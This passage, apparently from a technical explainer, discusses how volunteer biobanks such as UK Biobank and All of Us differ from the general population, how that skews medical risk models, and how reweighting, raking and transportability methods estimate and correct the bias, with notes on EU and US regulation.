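|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 47,535 | 52,840 | 0.90 |
| Women | 22,029 | 25,970 | 0.85 |
| Men | 25,506 | 26,870 | 0.95 |
| Least deprived quarter | 11,977 | 13,839 | 0.87 |
| Most deprived quarter | 11,920 | 12,277 | 0.97 |

The national rates came from cancer registrations in England, and 98.3% of the cohort's cases came from registrations of the same kind, but the two datasets still differ in other ways. The cohort excludes people who had already had cancer, which makes it somewhat healthier by design. The national figures stopped in 2017, so the researchers assumed that rates stayed the same afterwards. Because the pandemic reduced cancer diagnoses in 2020, this assumption makes the expected number of cases a little too high.

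The formula probably makes the estimated 10% shortfall too low. As the paper describes the method, the researchers stopped counting a person's expected risk at the date of diagnosis, but 1 − e^(−R) gives the chance of cancer over a period fixed in advance. At risks of this size, the mismatch would lower the expected number of cancers by about 6%, so the true shortfall could be nearer 15%. An earlier comparison by Fry and colleagues also found shortfalls above 10% at ages 70 to 74, with 11.8% less cancer among male volunteers and 18.1% less among female volunteers.

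The overall ratio of 0.90 averages over large differences between cancers. Of the 25 cancers examined, 17 differed clearly from the national rate. Prostate cancer and melanoma were about 20% more common among the volunteers. The other 15 were between 7% and 57% less common, with shortfalls of more than 30% for cancers of the cervix, lung, head and neck, and oesophagus. Someone building a prostate cancer model who knew only the overall ratio would wrongly expect the cohort to have too few cases.

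The excess of prostate cancer may come from more testing, as Fry and colleagues also thought. For melanoma, the researchers suggest that better-off volunteers spend more time in the sun or have their moles checked more often. To the extent that checking explains the excess, the volunteers have more diagnoses but not more disease, and a model trained on their data partly learns to predict who gets checked.

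The ratio for a single cancer can also differ between subgroups. For breast cancer, the SIR was 1.13 among women who joined before age 45 and below 1 at older ages. For melanoma, it was 0.88 in the most deprived quarter of the cohort and above 1 in the other three. Ratios varied with deprivation for ten cancers. As deprivation increased, they fell for prostate cancer and melanoma and rose for the other eight.

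The ratio of 0.97 in the most deprived quarter compares volunteers with the national average, not with their neighbours, because the researchers calculated expected cases from age, sex and birth year alone. Volunteers from deprived areas may therefore be less typical of those areas than the ratio suggests. If cancer were 10% more common in deprived areas than nationally, the ratio against their neighbours would be 0.88, almost the same shortfall as in the least deprived quarter. Settling this would require national cancer rates broken down by deprivation.

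### What the cohort does to a model's apparent calibration

These differences can make a good cancer model look badly calibrated. *External validation of risk prediction models for incident colorectal cancer* tested existing bowel cancer models on UK Biobank. Among men aged 60 to 64, it reports 141.2 cases per 100,000 person-years in the cohort and 159.9 in England. A model based only on age and sex that predicted the English rate exactly would seem to overestimate these men's risk by 13%. For women of the same age, the rates were 84 and 92.5, so the apparent overestimate would be 10%.

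For prostate cancer, the error goes the other way. If a model that is correct for the general population predicts 300 cases in a group of volunteers and an SIR of 1.2 applies, 360 will occur, and the model will appear to underestimate risk. A developer who raised every prediction by a fifth to fit the volunteers would then overestimate risk in the general population by a fifth. The cancer study's researchers think this kind of mismatch could explain why lung and bowel cancer models have seemed to overestimate risk in UK Biobank, and why the prostate model CanRisk-Prostate has seemed to underestimate it.

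However, an SIR alone does not show that a model will appear miscalibrated in the cohort, because the model's inputs may already account for the difference. Suppose 5% of smokers and 0.5% of non-smokers get lung cancer. In a population with 20% smokers, the average risk is 1.4%. In a cohort with 10% smokers, it is 0.95%, so the SIR is 0.68. A model that uses only age and sex would predict 1.4% for the volunteers and seem to overestimate risk by nearly half. A model that also uses smoking status would predict 0.95% for them and be calibrated in both groups. Developers should therefore compare the number of cases in the cohort with both the national rates and the model's predictions, to see how much of the gap the inputs explain.

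### Flaws in the benchmark and in the records

Non-response can also bias the surveys used as benchmarks. If 20% of a population smokes, and a survey gets answers from 60% of the non-smokers and 45% of the smokers, the survey estimate will be 15.8%. A volunteer cohort with 15% smokers will then seem almost perfectly representative, although it is five percentage points below the true figure. Weighting the survey by age and neighbourhood corrects this only to the extent that those variables explain who refused. If the same kinds of people avoid both surveys and biobanks, which seems likely, the comparison makes the cohort look more representative than it is.

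Race and ethnicity are hard to compare because the data on them are often poor. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) describe several reasons in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Records from underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete or wrong. Curators merge small groups into "other" or "mixed", and countries define their categories differently. Sometimes staff fill in an answer that the patient should have given.

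Missing answers alone can make the comparison meaningless. If a dataset of 1,000 people records 96 as Black, 704 as something else and 200 as unknown, an analyst who ignores the unknowns will report that 12% are Black, but the true figure could be anywhere from 9.6% to 29.6%. Real cases rarely reach either extreme, but the range is wide enough that Black people could be either under-represented or heavily over-represented relative to most benchmarks.

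A match on demographics also does not show that the two groups match on traits neither dataset recorded, such as a family history of cancer or a habit of seeing the doctor early. The bowel cancer paper describes UK Biobank as representative of the country in age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation within the ages it recruited. Fry and colleagues' participation rates contradict this for age and deprivation, but even if it were true, the volunteers would still have lower cancer rates. Comparing outcome rates can reveal the effect of an unrecorded trait without identifying the trait. This requires outcome counts for a whole population, which registries don't have for outcomes such as a week of depression.

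### Recording what the comparison found

Later users of the dataset need this information. Alderman and colleagues present the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project on health data for AI with more than 350 contributors from 58 countries. Eighteen recommendations cover what dataset builders should document, and eleven cover what people who train or test models on the dataset should report. The table applies some of the documentation recommendations to the data in the UK Biobank cancer study.

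| What to document | Entry for the cancer data |
|---|---|
| How people came to be in the data | Invitations to people living within 25 miles of 22 centres, of whom 5.5% joined |
| Who is missing, and why | Anyone diagnosed with cancer before joining, because the researchers removed them |
| Missing answers | Household income, for 70,668 people (15%) |
| Source of the outcome | Cancer and death registries, with under 2% of diagnoses from members' own reports |
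| Differences in data collection | Cancer records end in 2016 for Wales, 2020 for England and 2021 for Scotland |

A developer who did not know about the last entry could label a Welsh woman diagnosed with cancer in 2018 as cancer-free, and a model trained on such labels would learn that living in Wales lowers cancer risk.

For race, ethnicity and similar attributes, Alderman and colleagues ask curators to state who supplied the information, whether anyone merged or altered the categories, and how many people are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Curators should give only totals where publishing an attribute could identify or endanger someone. Developers should name in advance the groups for which the model might perform poorly, report its performance for each with a measure of uncertainty, and state which groups the data could not cover.

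The recommendations are based on expert agreement, reached through several rounds of voting, not on evidence that following them improves models. The intended users should be "appropriately represented", but the recommendations set no threshold for this, so developers have to decide what it means for their own model and defend the decision.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

European law will make some of this compulsory. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to train and test them on data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could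 harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and address any biases they find. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so the kind of comparison described above is the natural way to argue that a dataset is representative enough.

As of December 2026, none of this is binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duty, partly because the technical standards were late. The duty will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need approval from an outside body, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists separately as high-risk, including emergency triage. A system already on the market when the duty starts to apply to it will come under Article 10 only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.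 The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough to limit the Act's requirements.

A Commission proposal from December 2025 would have exempted medical devices from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including this duty, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. In May 2026, the Council and the European Parliament agreed to keep devices within the Act's full scope, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Parliament is due to vote in December on the wider reform of device law, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

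European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which developers need to find out who is missing from their dataset. One part of the European Union's July amendment already lets developers of any AI system use such data to detect and correct serious biases, provided that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep the data secure, share them with no one and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

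The United States relies on advice to device makers. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), together with the Canadian and British regulators, published principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is that datasets should represent the intended patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA went further, asking companies to explain in their applications how their training and test data represent those patients and to report the device's performance by characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but the agency decides whether a company's evidence is good enough for the device to be sold.

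## Weighting volunteers to match the population

Developers who know which people are scarce in a cohort can make the ones who did join count for more. If one in ten people of a certain kind joined, each of them can stand for ten people in the population. If only one in forty joined, each can stand for forty. This number is the inverse probability weight, one divided by the person's chance of joining:

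w = 1 / P(S = 1 | X)

Here X is the set of characteristics the analyst uses for weighting, which may differ from the model's inputs. The weights cancel out the selection. Someone with a 2.5% chance of joining counts 40 times if they join and not at all if they don't, so on average they count once, like everyone else in the population.

In the two-group example, 10% of A and 2.5% of B joined, and within each group the rate was the same for people who would fall ill and people who would not, so the weights are 10 and 40. Only the ratio matters, and analysts usually rescale weights to average 1, which gives 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B. Among 1,000 volunteers, the 800 from A then count as 500 people, of whom 50 fall ill. The 200 from B also count as 500, of whom 100 fall ill. The weighted average risk is 15%, the same as in the population, while the unweighted average is 12%.

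The weighted estimate is less precise, because half of it now depends on only 200 people. A formula named after the statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size, the size of an unweighted sample that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 1,000 volunteers, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640. The formula is an approximation that treats everyone's outcome as equally variable. In this example, outcomes vary more in B, whose members have the larger weights, so the true figure is closer to 560.

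### Estimating the chance of joining

In practice, nobody knows each volunteer's chance of joining, so analysts estimate it. They pool the cohort with a reference sample that represents the target population, then fit a classifier to tell the two apart, as they do when comparing a cohort with its benchmark. The data in the table combine the 12,500 volunteers with a random sample of 2,000 people from the population.

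| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| People in the reference sample | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| P, the share of rows that are volunteers | 90.9% | 71.4% |
| 1 / P | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| (1 − P) / P | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The classifier's probability P is not the chance of joining, since it also depends on the size of the reference sample. If that sample contains a random fraction f of the population, then among people with the same characteristics

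P / (1 − P) = P(S = 1 | X) / f

The chance of joining is therefore proportional to P / (1 − P), and the weight is proportional to (1 − P) / P. In the table, this correctly gives B four times the weight of A. Using 1 / P instead would give B only about 1.3 times the weight. Chen, Guide and colleagues (2025) warn in *RAILS* that an ordinary classifier fitted to pooled data generally gives biased estimates of participation, and they build a correction into the fitting.

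Real studies use more than one characteristic, and often the interaction between every pair, which can produce thousands of predictors. Analysts commonly fit the classifier with LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors that contribute little. If the reference survey deliberately sampled some groups more heavily, analysts must also apply the survey's own weights. Otherwise, the weighted cohort will match the survey's sample instead of the population.

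### Weights from population totals

Pooling requires a separate record for each person in the reference sample, but sometimes only totals are available. Post-stratification can use totals if they give the number of people in each combination of characteristics, or cell, such as women aged 65 or over. Each volunteer's weight is their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the cohort. In the two-group example, the weight for B is 50% / 20% = 2.5, the same as before.

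When analysts weight on many characteristics, some cells will contain few volunteers or none, and population totals may not be published for every combination. Raking needs only the totals for each characteristic separately. Analysts adjust the weights to match one characteristic, then the next, and repeat the cycle until all of them match.

Suppose half of a population are men and half are under 60. A cohort of 1,000 has 100 men and 200 women under 60, and 300 men and 400 women aged 60 or over. Men make up 40% of the cohort, so the first step multiplies their weights by 1.25 and women's by 0.83. People under 60 now make up 29% of the weighted cohort, so the second step multiplies their weights by 1.71 and everyone else's by 0.71. The age groups now match the population, but men make up only 47.9% of the weighted cohort, so the analyst adjusts for sex again. After a few more rounds, both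 sex and age match the population.

Raking on variables separately cannot correct a gap that appears only in their combinations. The cohort of 1,000 in the previous section had the right number of women and of people aged 65 or over, but only five older women where a representative sample would have 100. Because both totals already match the population, raking on age and sex gives everyone a weight of 1. Post-stratification on age and sex together gives each of the five older women a weight of 20, which corrects their share but reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 345.

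Analysts can also rake on chosen combinations of characteristics, though the calculation may then have no solution. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, raking on all pairs of characteristics, starting from equal weights, failed in over 99% of runs. Their method starts from inverse probability weights, adds the most informative combinations one at a time, and removes the latest additions if raking fails.

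### What the weights assume

Weighting removes selection bias only if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who will fall ill are as likely to volunteer as those who will not.

The second version of the two-group example violates this condition. People in B who will fall ill join at 1.5% and the others at 3%, so the risk among B's volunteers is 11.1% instead of 20%. Weighting by group makes B's volunteers count for more, so that A and B have equal shares, but the risk among B's volunteers stays at 11.1%. The weighted average is (10% + 11.1%) / 2, or about 10.6%. The unweighted figure was 10.2% and the true one is 15%, so the weights remove less than a tenth of the error.

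If tiredness explains the difference in joining and the cohort has recorded it, weighting by both group and tiredness brings B's risk back to 20% and the average to 15%. But the reference data must also include tiredness, and census data do not. In practice, the choice of weighting variables depends as much on which questions appear in both questionnaires as on what researchers know about why people volunteer.

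Barry and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this first condition from the data. Weights that don't account for the main reasons people joined still change the results, which may give the false impression that the bias is gone.

The second condition is common support, meaning that the volunteers include people from every group in the target population. Weighting can't represent a group if nobody from it joins. If only a handful join, the condition holds but their weights are very large. Analysts sometimes narrow the target population to avoid these problems. Weights for UK Biobank, for example, usually aim to represent only people aged 40 to 69.

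The Heckman correction is an alternative to weighting that allows for unrecorded reasons for joining. It models participation and the outcome together and estimates how strongly the unexplained parts of each are correlated. It needs at least one characteristic that affects participation but not the outcome, which is hard to find. It also assumes that the unexplained parts are normally distributed. Barry and colleagues describe a genetic study of intelligence scores from UK Biobank's follow-up. Only 3 of the study's 11 significant genome regions remained significant after the correction.

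### Weighting UK Biobank

In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (2024), van Alten and colleagues pooled data on 491,268 UK Biobank members with data on 687,491 people from the 2011 census. They kept only census records of people who had been the right age and lived near an assessment centre, so the target population was everyone UK Biobank could have invited. The two sources shared ten characteristics, including education, employment, home ownership, number of cars and self-reported health. These characteristics, together with all pairs of their categories, produced 4,820 predictors.

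Weighting brought the averages much closer to the census. The share of members in poor health rose from 4.4% to 8.5%, against 9.3% in the census, and home ownership fell from 89.9% to 75.3%, against 73.6%.

The researchers then compared 21 associations between pairs of characteristics and found that every association differed between UK Biobank and the census. In the census, people in poor health were 50 percentage points less likely than others to have a job, but in UK Biobank the gap was only 30 points. Some associations had opposite signs in the two datasets. People born before 1950 were about five points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely in UK Biobank. Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no characteristics and 78% in those between numerical ones.

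However, these tests used the same characteristics as the participation model behind the weights. The model also included pairs of characteristics, so it could adjust directly for the associations being tested. Van Alten and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they left out both characteristics in each yes-or-no association and estimated the weights again. The average reduction in bias fell to 69%. It presumably remained substantial because the other characteristics carry much of the same information (employment status, for example, is closely related to age and health). Weighting would probably reduce bias less for an outcome with weaker links to jobs, cars and housing.

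Weighting reduces UK Biobank's statistical information by about two-thirds. Based only on the spread of the weights, the effective sample size is 200,810, or 41% of the cohort. When the researchers calculated it separately for individual regressions, the average was 156,698, or 32%, which makes confidence intervals about 1.8 times as wide. A weighted UK Biobank is still far larger than most health surveys, but a developer studying a rare disease may not have enough cases to accept the loss of precision.

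Schoeler and colleagues used the Health Survey for England as their reference. It has data on smoking, drinking and body weight that the census lacks, but only 64% to 68% of the people approached took part, compared with 95% for the census. They chose 14 variables that had few missing answers and could be coded the same way in the survey and UK Biobank. They acknowledge that they may have missed important reasons for joining UK Biobank. Their final data covered 393,299 UK Biobank members in England who identified as white and 21,816 survey respondents.

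The weights, scaled to average 1, ranged from 0.02 to 50.01, so the most heavily weighted member counted as much as 2,500 of the most lightly weighted ones. The weights removed an average of 91% of the bias in correlations among the 14 variables. Weights calculated for members held out of the participation model removed 90%, so the model had not simply memorised its data. This test used new people but the same variables, so it does not show how well the weights work for a variable outside the model.

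Schoeler and colleagues used the weights mainly to check genetic findings. They examined 1,690 associations between genetic variants and 19 traits. Weighting reduced the estimated effect by at least a fifth in 25% of them and increased it by at least a fifth in 17%, but did not convincingly reverse any. Genetic correlations, which measure how far two traits share genetic causes, changed by 0.07 on average. The correlation between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31, but only 5 of the 153 correlations changed by a statistically significant amount. Weighting affected results for education, diet and smoking the most, and affected those for cholesterol and blood pressure less.

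One of their checks needed no reference survey. Genes outside the sex chromosomes cannot determine a person's sex, so if they appear to predict it in a cohort, the likely reason is that genes affect participation differently in men and women. In UK Biobank, such genes appeared to explain 2.1% of the variation in sex before weighting and 1.2% after. The weighted estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that much of this selection remained, even though sex was one of the 14 variables.

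### Weighting All of Us

All of Us needs a different correction because its participants are less healthy than the population in some respects. Kambara and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 17.4% of American adults. Participants were also older and more often female, and 46.2% had a college degree, compared with 32.6%.

The researchers estimated weights using the ten characteristics they had compared and a reference sample of 16,639 people from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). They then post-stratified the weights so that the weighted cohort exactly matched official population totals for age, sex and race. To test the weights, they compared associations between every pair of characteristics in the cohort with the same associations in NHANES. The R², which measures how closely the two sets of associations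 follow a straight line and equals 1 for a perfect fit, rose from 0.74 to 0.96.

This test also used only characteristics that had been used to build the weights, and Kambara and colleagues did not report a test on characteristics left out of the weighting. NHANES is itself an imperfect standard. Its interview response rate was 51.0% in the years before the pandemic and 34.6% in 2021 to 2023, so the weights may reproduce some of the survey's own selection.

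Other teams have checked All of Us weights against characteristics they had not used in the weighting. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Weighting the United States All of Us Research Program data*, raked 100,391 participants on age, sex, race, region, income and home ownership. Chen and colleagues weighted 213,520 participants on similar characteristics plus education. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, in *Comparative Evaluation of Reweighting Methods to Address Selection Bias*, compared several methods on 296,617 participants.

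| Weights | Characteristics left out | Change in the gap from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Six measures of health, habits and insurance | 19% smaller |
| Chen and colleagues | Usual place of care | 45% smaller |
| Chen and colleagues | Self-rated health | 28% smaller |
| Chen and colleagues | Health insurance | 24% larger |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Social and demographic characteristics | 73% to 77% smaller |

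The studies measured the gap in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. But the weights worked best for social characteristics, which resemble those used to calculate the weights, and much less well for health, which medical models predict.

The 19% figure probably overstates how much raking helped. Most of that improvement came from smoking, where the benchmark looks wrong. Wang and colleagues give 16.1% as the share of American adults who have ever smoked, but in the NHANES data that Kambara and colleagues used it is about 40%. Raking lowered the cohort's figure from 35.1% to 30.1%, which is closer to 16.1% but further from 40%. Without smoking, the average gap shrank by only 11%. The estimates for high blood pressure and coronary artery disease moved away from the benchmark. Raking also left education almost unchanged, because it was not among the six characteristics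 used. After weighting, 65.6% of the sample were college graduates, against 29.8% of the population.

Mitchell and colleagues found that adding a raking step to inverse probability weights almost eliminated the differences in the characteristics used for weighting, but reduced the effective sample size. They recommend plain inverse probability weights for most purposes. In a Pew Research Center study of online panels, cited by Wang and colleagues, three methods performed similarly, each removing about 30% of the bias. Pew concluded that choosing the right variables improved accuracy, especially variables related to the survey's subject. For a medical model, this suggests using a reference sample with health information, even if it is smaller than the census.

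Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *To weight or not to weight?*, tested weighting on an association whose approximate size is known. According to national statistics, women's odds of colorectal cancer are about 24% to 34% lower than men's. In All of Us they were 9% lower before weighting and 5% lower afterwards, slightly further from the national figures, but this change is well within the margin of error. In a University of Michigan biobank that recruited mainly surgical patients, the difference grew from 15% to 20% with inverse probability weights and to 29% with post-stratification. In UK Biobank the difference was about 32% before weighting and hardly changed.

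The Michigan weights included cancer, diabetes and other conditions that had affected recruitment, while the All of Us weights relied mostly on demographic and social characteristics. This may explain why weighting helped in Michigan, but three cohorts and one association are too few to tell.

### Training a model on weighted data

A developer can use the same weights while training a model. Training normally adjusts the model's parameters to make its average loss as small as possible, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. Weighted training multiplies each person's loss by their weight:

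weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × loss(yᵢ, pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is person i's outcome and pᵢ is the model's prediction. An error on someone with a weight of 2.5 adds four times as much to the loss as the same error on someone with a weight of 0.625.

Whether weighting helps depends on the model. In the first version of the two-group example, a model without group as an input predicts 12% for everyone. Weighted training raises this to 15%, which is right on average but still too high for A and too low for B. A model with group as an input learns 10% and 20% with or without weights, so weighting cannot improve it. In a more complicated model, the weights would make the estimates less precise.

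Weights also help a model that is too simple to fit the true risks. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to three ages, weighting the ages equally raises the predicted risk at 70 from about 20% to 23%, closer to the true 25%. The line fits better at 70 partly by fitting worse at 60, so the weighting is an improvement only if the target population has equal numbers of people at each age.

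Weighting may be most useful for a characteristic that researchers can record but clinics cannot. If developers know who in the cohort was often tired, and have reference data on tiredness, they can use it for the weights without making it an input, so doctors don't have to ask about it. A model whose only input is group then learns a risk of 20% for group B instead of 11.1%.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reports a test of this kind with models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from heart tracings. Only patients who had been tested had a known outcome, and testing depended partly on a factor that the models could not use. In the simulations, this selection could reverse a model's ranking of patients. Weights based on the model's own inputs made no difference, but weights that also used the hidden factor restored a correct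 ranking, with an AUC of 0.638, even though the factor was still not a model input. The simulation's designers knew the hidden factor, but developers usually would not.

### Extreme weights and flexible models

A few very large weights can make training unstable. In the cohort with five older women, each had a weight of 20. If one of them falls ill, a flexible model could learn from the weighted data that older women have a 20% risk, and if none does, it could learn that they have no risk.

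Analysts often limit the effect of extreme weights by trimming them, which means replacing them with less extreme ones. Salvatore and colleagues replaced the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of weights with the nearest weight in the middle 95%. Trimming brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove. Capping the five women's weights at 5 raises the effective sample size from 345 to about 835, but older women then make up only 2.7% of the weighted cohort instead of 10%. No single cap is right for every case, so developers should check how much the model's predictions change when they use different caps.

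Weighting can have little effect on very flexible models. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) describes experiments that trained neural networks with one class of examples weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most of the weights tested, the results after enough training were indistinguishable from those of unweighted networks.

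Weighting can have little effect on a large enough network because the network can eventually classify every training example correctly. Its loss on each example is then close to zero, and multiplying that loss by a weight of 256 makes little difference. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect mathematically, in an account that depends on the model being able to separate the classes in its training data.

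Developers can preserve some of the weights' influence by stopping training early or by using L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters and so discourages the network from fitting every example perfectly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights had a clear effect with L2 regularisation, but not with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. However, the weights' influence then depends on settings unrelated to them, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes, so a weight of 40 no longer means that a volunteer stands for 40 people.

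These experiments mostly classified images, and identical images have the same label. Medical outcomes are less predictable. Of two people with the same age, weight and blood pressure, one may develop diabetes and the other not, and no model can classify both correctly from those inputs. Weights should therefore affect a risk model with a modest number of inputs more than they affect an image classifier. They are likely to have less effect on a model trained on scans or months of watch readings, because it has enough detail about each person to memorise the outcome.

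Weighted training helped little in a small test on health data. Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to identify diabetes from age and body mass index in NHANES. This survey supplies weights because it deliberately includes extra older people. With the test data weighted to represent the country, the AUC was 0.809 for the model trained without weights and 0.830 for the one trained with them.

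The advantage disappeared in a second experiment, which tested the models on people held out of training. The AUC was 0.768 without weights and 0.763 with them. The first experiment probably tested the models on their own training data, and weighting may have made the model fit the heavily weighted people too closely. Theory also predicts no benefit here, because age was one of the model's inputs. Oh and colleagues found that weighting the test data made a larger and more consistent difference than weighting the training data.

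### From associations to predictions

Most of the evidence for weighting concerns averages and associations, so the 87% figure for UK Biobank does not mean that weighting removes 87% of a model's error. An association between two characteristics leaves out all others, whereas a prediction model may use dozens of inputs, including those that explain who joined. The distorted link between age and health in UK Biobank would mislead a model that used age alone, but a model that also used employment, education and housing might predict correctly without weights.

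The UK Biobank work comes closest to prediction in its analysis of deaths, which the census data did not contain. Van Alten and colleagues found that weighting changed the link with death only slightly for most habits, but substantially for physical inactivity. Before weighting, members who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of those who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, the ratio was 2.03. A model trained without weights could therefore underestimate the risk for inactive people, unless its other inputs made up the difference. The analysis has no outside benchmark to confirm that 2.03 is closer to the truth.

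Developers can easily check whether weights matter for their own model by training it with and without them and comparing the predictions for each group. Oh and colleagues recommend using weights as this kind of check and keeping the simpler method if the results agree. But agreement is only weak reassurance. In the second version of the example, a model with group as an input would predict 11.1% for B with or without the weights, although the true risk is 20%.

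## Estimating how a model performs on people who did not volunteer

Developers often have outcomes only for volunteers, but they can still estimate how well a model would perform in the target population. The simplest way is to reweight the model's errors on volunteers in the test set. Suppose the average loss is 0.30 in group A and 0.60 in group B. In a cohort that is 80% A and 20% B, the average loss is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.36. Weighting each volunteer in A by 0.625 and each volunteer in B by 2.5, as calculated earlier, changes this average to 0.45, which is what the loss would be in a population split equally between the groups.

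Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use the term "prediction error modifier" for a characteristic, such as group membership, that the size of the model's errors varies with. If the loss were 0.30 in both groups, the mix of groups would not affect the average loss. Their method needs a sample of the target population with the same characteristics recorded, but it does not need outcomes for that sample. The method works even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as people with the same characteristics have the same risks in both populations and the volunteers include every kind of person in the target population.

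Reweighting can also change which model a developer should choose. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.36 in A and 0.45 in B. Its average loss is higher than the first model's in the cohort (0.378 against 0.36) but lower in the population (0.405 against 0.45).

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) estimated how a lung cancer model would perform among all Americans eligible for screening. It used six-year outcomes for 25,825 members of a screening trial, who were better educated and less ethnically diverse than eligible people nationally. It represented the national population with 189 people from NHANES, for whom it had no outcomes. It measured loss with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0).

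Weighting gave a Brier score of 0.052. Morrison and colleagues also modelled how the loss depends on people's characteristics and averaged the predicted loss over the survey sample, which gave 0.049. A combination of the two methods, which works if either one is right, also gave 0.049. All three scores were well above the score from the trial data alone.

A Brier score can be higher because the outcome is more common, even if the predictions are just as good. If everyone has a 3% risk and the model predicts exactly 3%, the score is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029. If both are 5%, it is 0.048. Part of the increase could therefore be because eligible people nationally have a higher risk of lung cancer than the trial's participants.

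### When the cohort lacks the reason for joining

Reweighting fails when something unrecorded affects both participation and the outcome. In one version of the two-group example, people in B who will fall ill join at half the rate of the others in B. The model then predicts a risk of 11.1% for B instead of 20%, and its Brier score in B is 0.099 among volunteers but 0.168 in the population. For both groups together, the score is 0.092 among volunteers, 0.094 after reweighting and 0.129 in the population.

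*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) suggests calculating how much such selection could matter. The analyst multiplies the volunteers' odds of illness by a chosen factor, recalculates the loss, and repeats this for a range of factors. An outside estimate of how many people in the population fall ill narrows the range. If the developer in the example knows that the overall risk is 15%, the factor must be about 1.5, which gives an estimated Brier score of 0.129, the correct value.

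The estimates for the separate groups are still wrong. The estimate is 0.124 for group A, where the true score is 0.090, and 0.135 for group B, where the true score is 0.168. The method applies the same factor to everyone, although only B's volunteers are unrepresentative.

The range can be wide when the outside estimate is vague. Steingrimsson and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted death within ten years of heart surgery. They tested the model on patients who had declined to join a randomised trial, to estimate how it would perform on those who had joined. Among those who declined, 18.6% died. If the rate among those who joined was between half and double that, the model's Brier score for them could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. A model that gave every patient a 50% risk would score 0.25.

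### An upper bound on the loss

Liu and colleagues presented another approach at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026. Their method searches the cohort for further characteristics that affected who joined, then calculates an upper limit for the loss in the target population. Developers need three kinds of data:

- the volunteers' inputs and outcomes, along with other characteristics that might have affected participation
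- the full distribution in the target population of at least one characteristic known to affect participation, such as age or income from a census
- the population average and variance of every other characteristic under consideration, which published survey tables may supply

They do not need inputs and outcomes for anyone in the target population. The formula is

upper bound = average over volunteers of (w × φ × loss)

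- w is the post-stratification weight for the known selection variables (population share divided by cohort share).
- φ allows for the remaining selection variables. Among volunteers with the same known values, the developer finds the share who have this person's inputs and outcome. The developer calculates that share separately for each value of the remaining variables, takes the highest, and divides it by the share among all of them together.
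- The loss is the model's error for this person.

φ relies on the fact that the share of the population with given inputs and outcome is an average of the shares at each value of the remaining variables. Developers don't know how common each value is among people with the same known characteristics, but the average cannot exceed the largest of these shares. They can take the shares from the volunteers because the method assumes that volunteers and other people who match on all the selection variables have the same mix of inputs and outcomes.

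In the two-group example, group can serve as the known selection variable and tiredness as the remaining one. In B, tired people have a 50% risk of illness and the others have a 5.9% risk. Suppose tiredness has no link with illness in A. For volunteers in B, φ is 50% / 11.1% = 4.5 for those who fell ill and 94.1% / 88.9% = 1.06 for those who stayed healthy.

| Volunteers | People | w | φ | Loss (Brier) | People × w × φ × loss |
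|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fell ill | 1,000 | 0.635 | 1 | 0.8100 | 514 |
| A, stayed healthy | 9,000 | 0.635 | 1 | 0.0100 | 57 |
| B, fell ill | 300 | 2.352 | 4.5 | 0.7901 | 2,509 |
| B, stayed healthy | 2,400 | 2.352 | 1.06 | 0.0123 | 74 |

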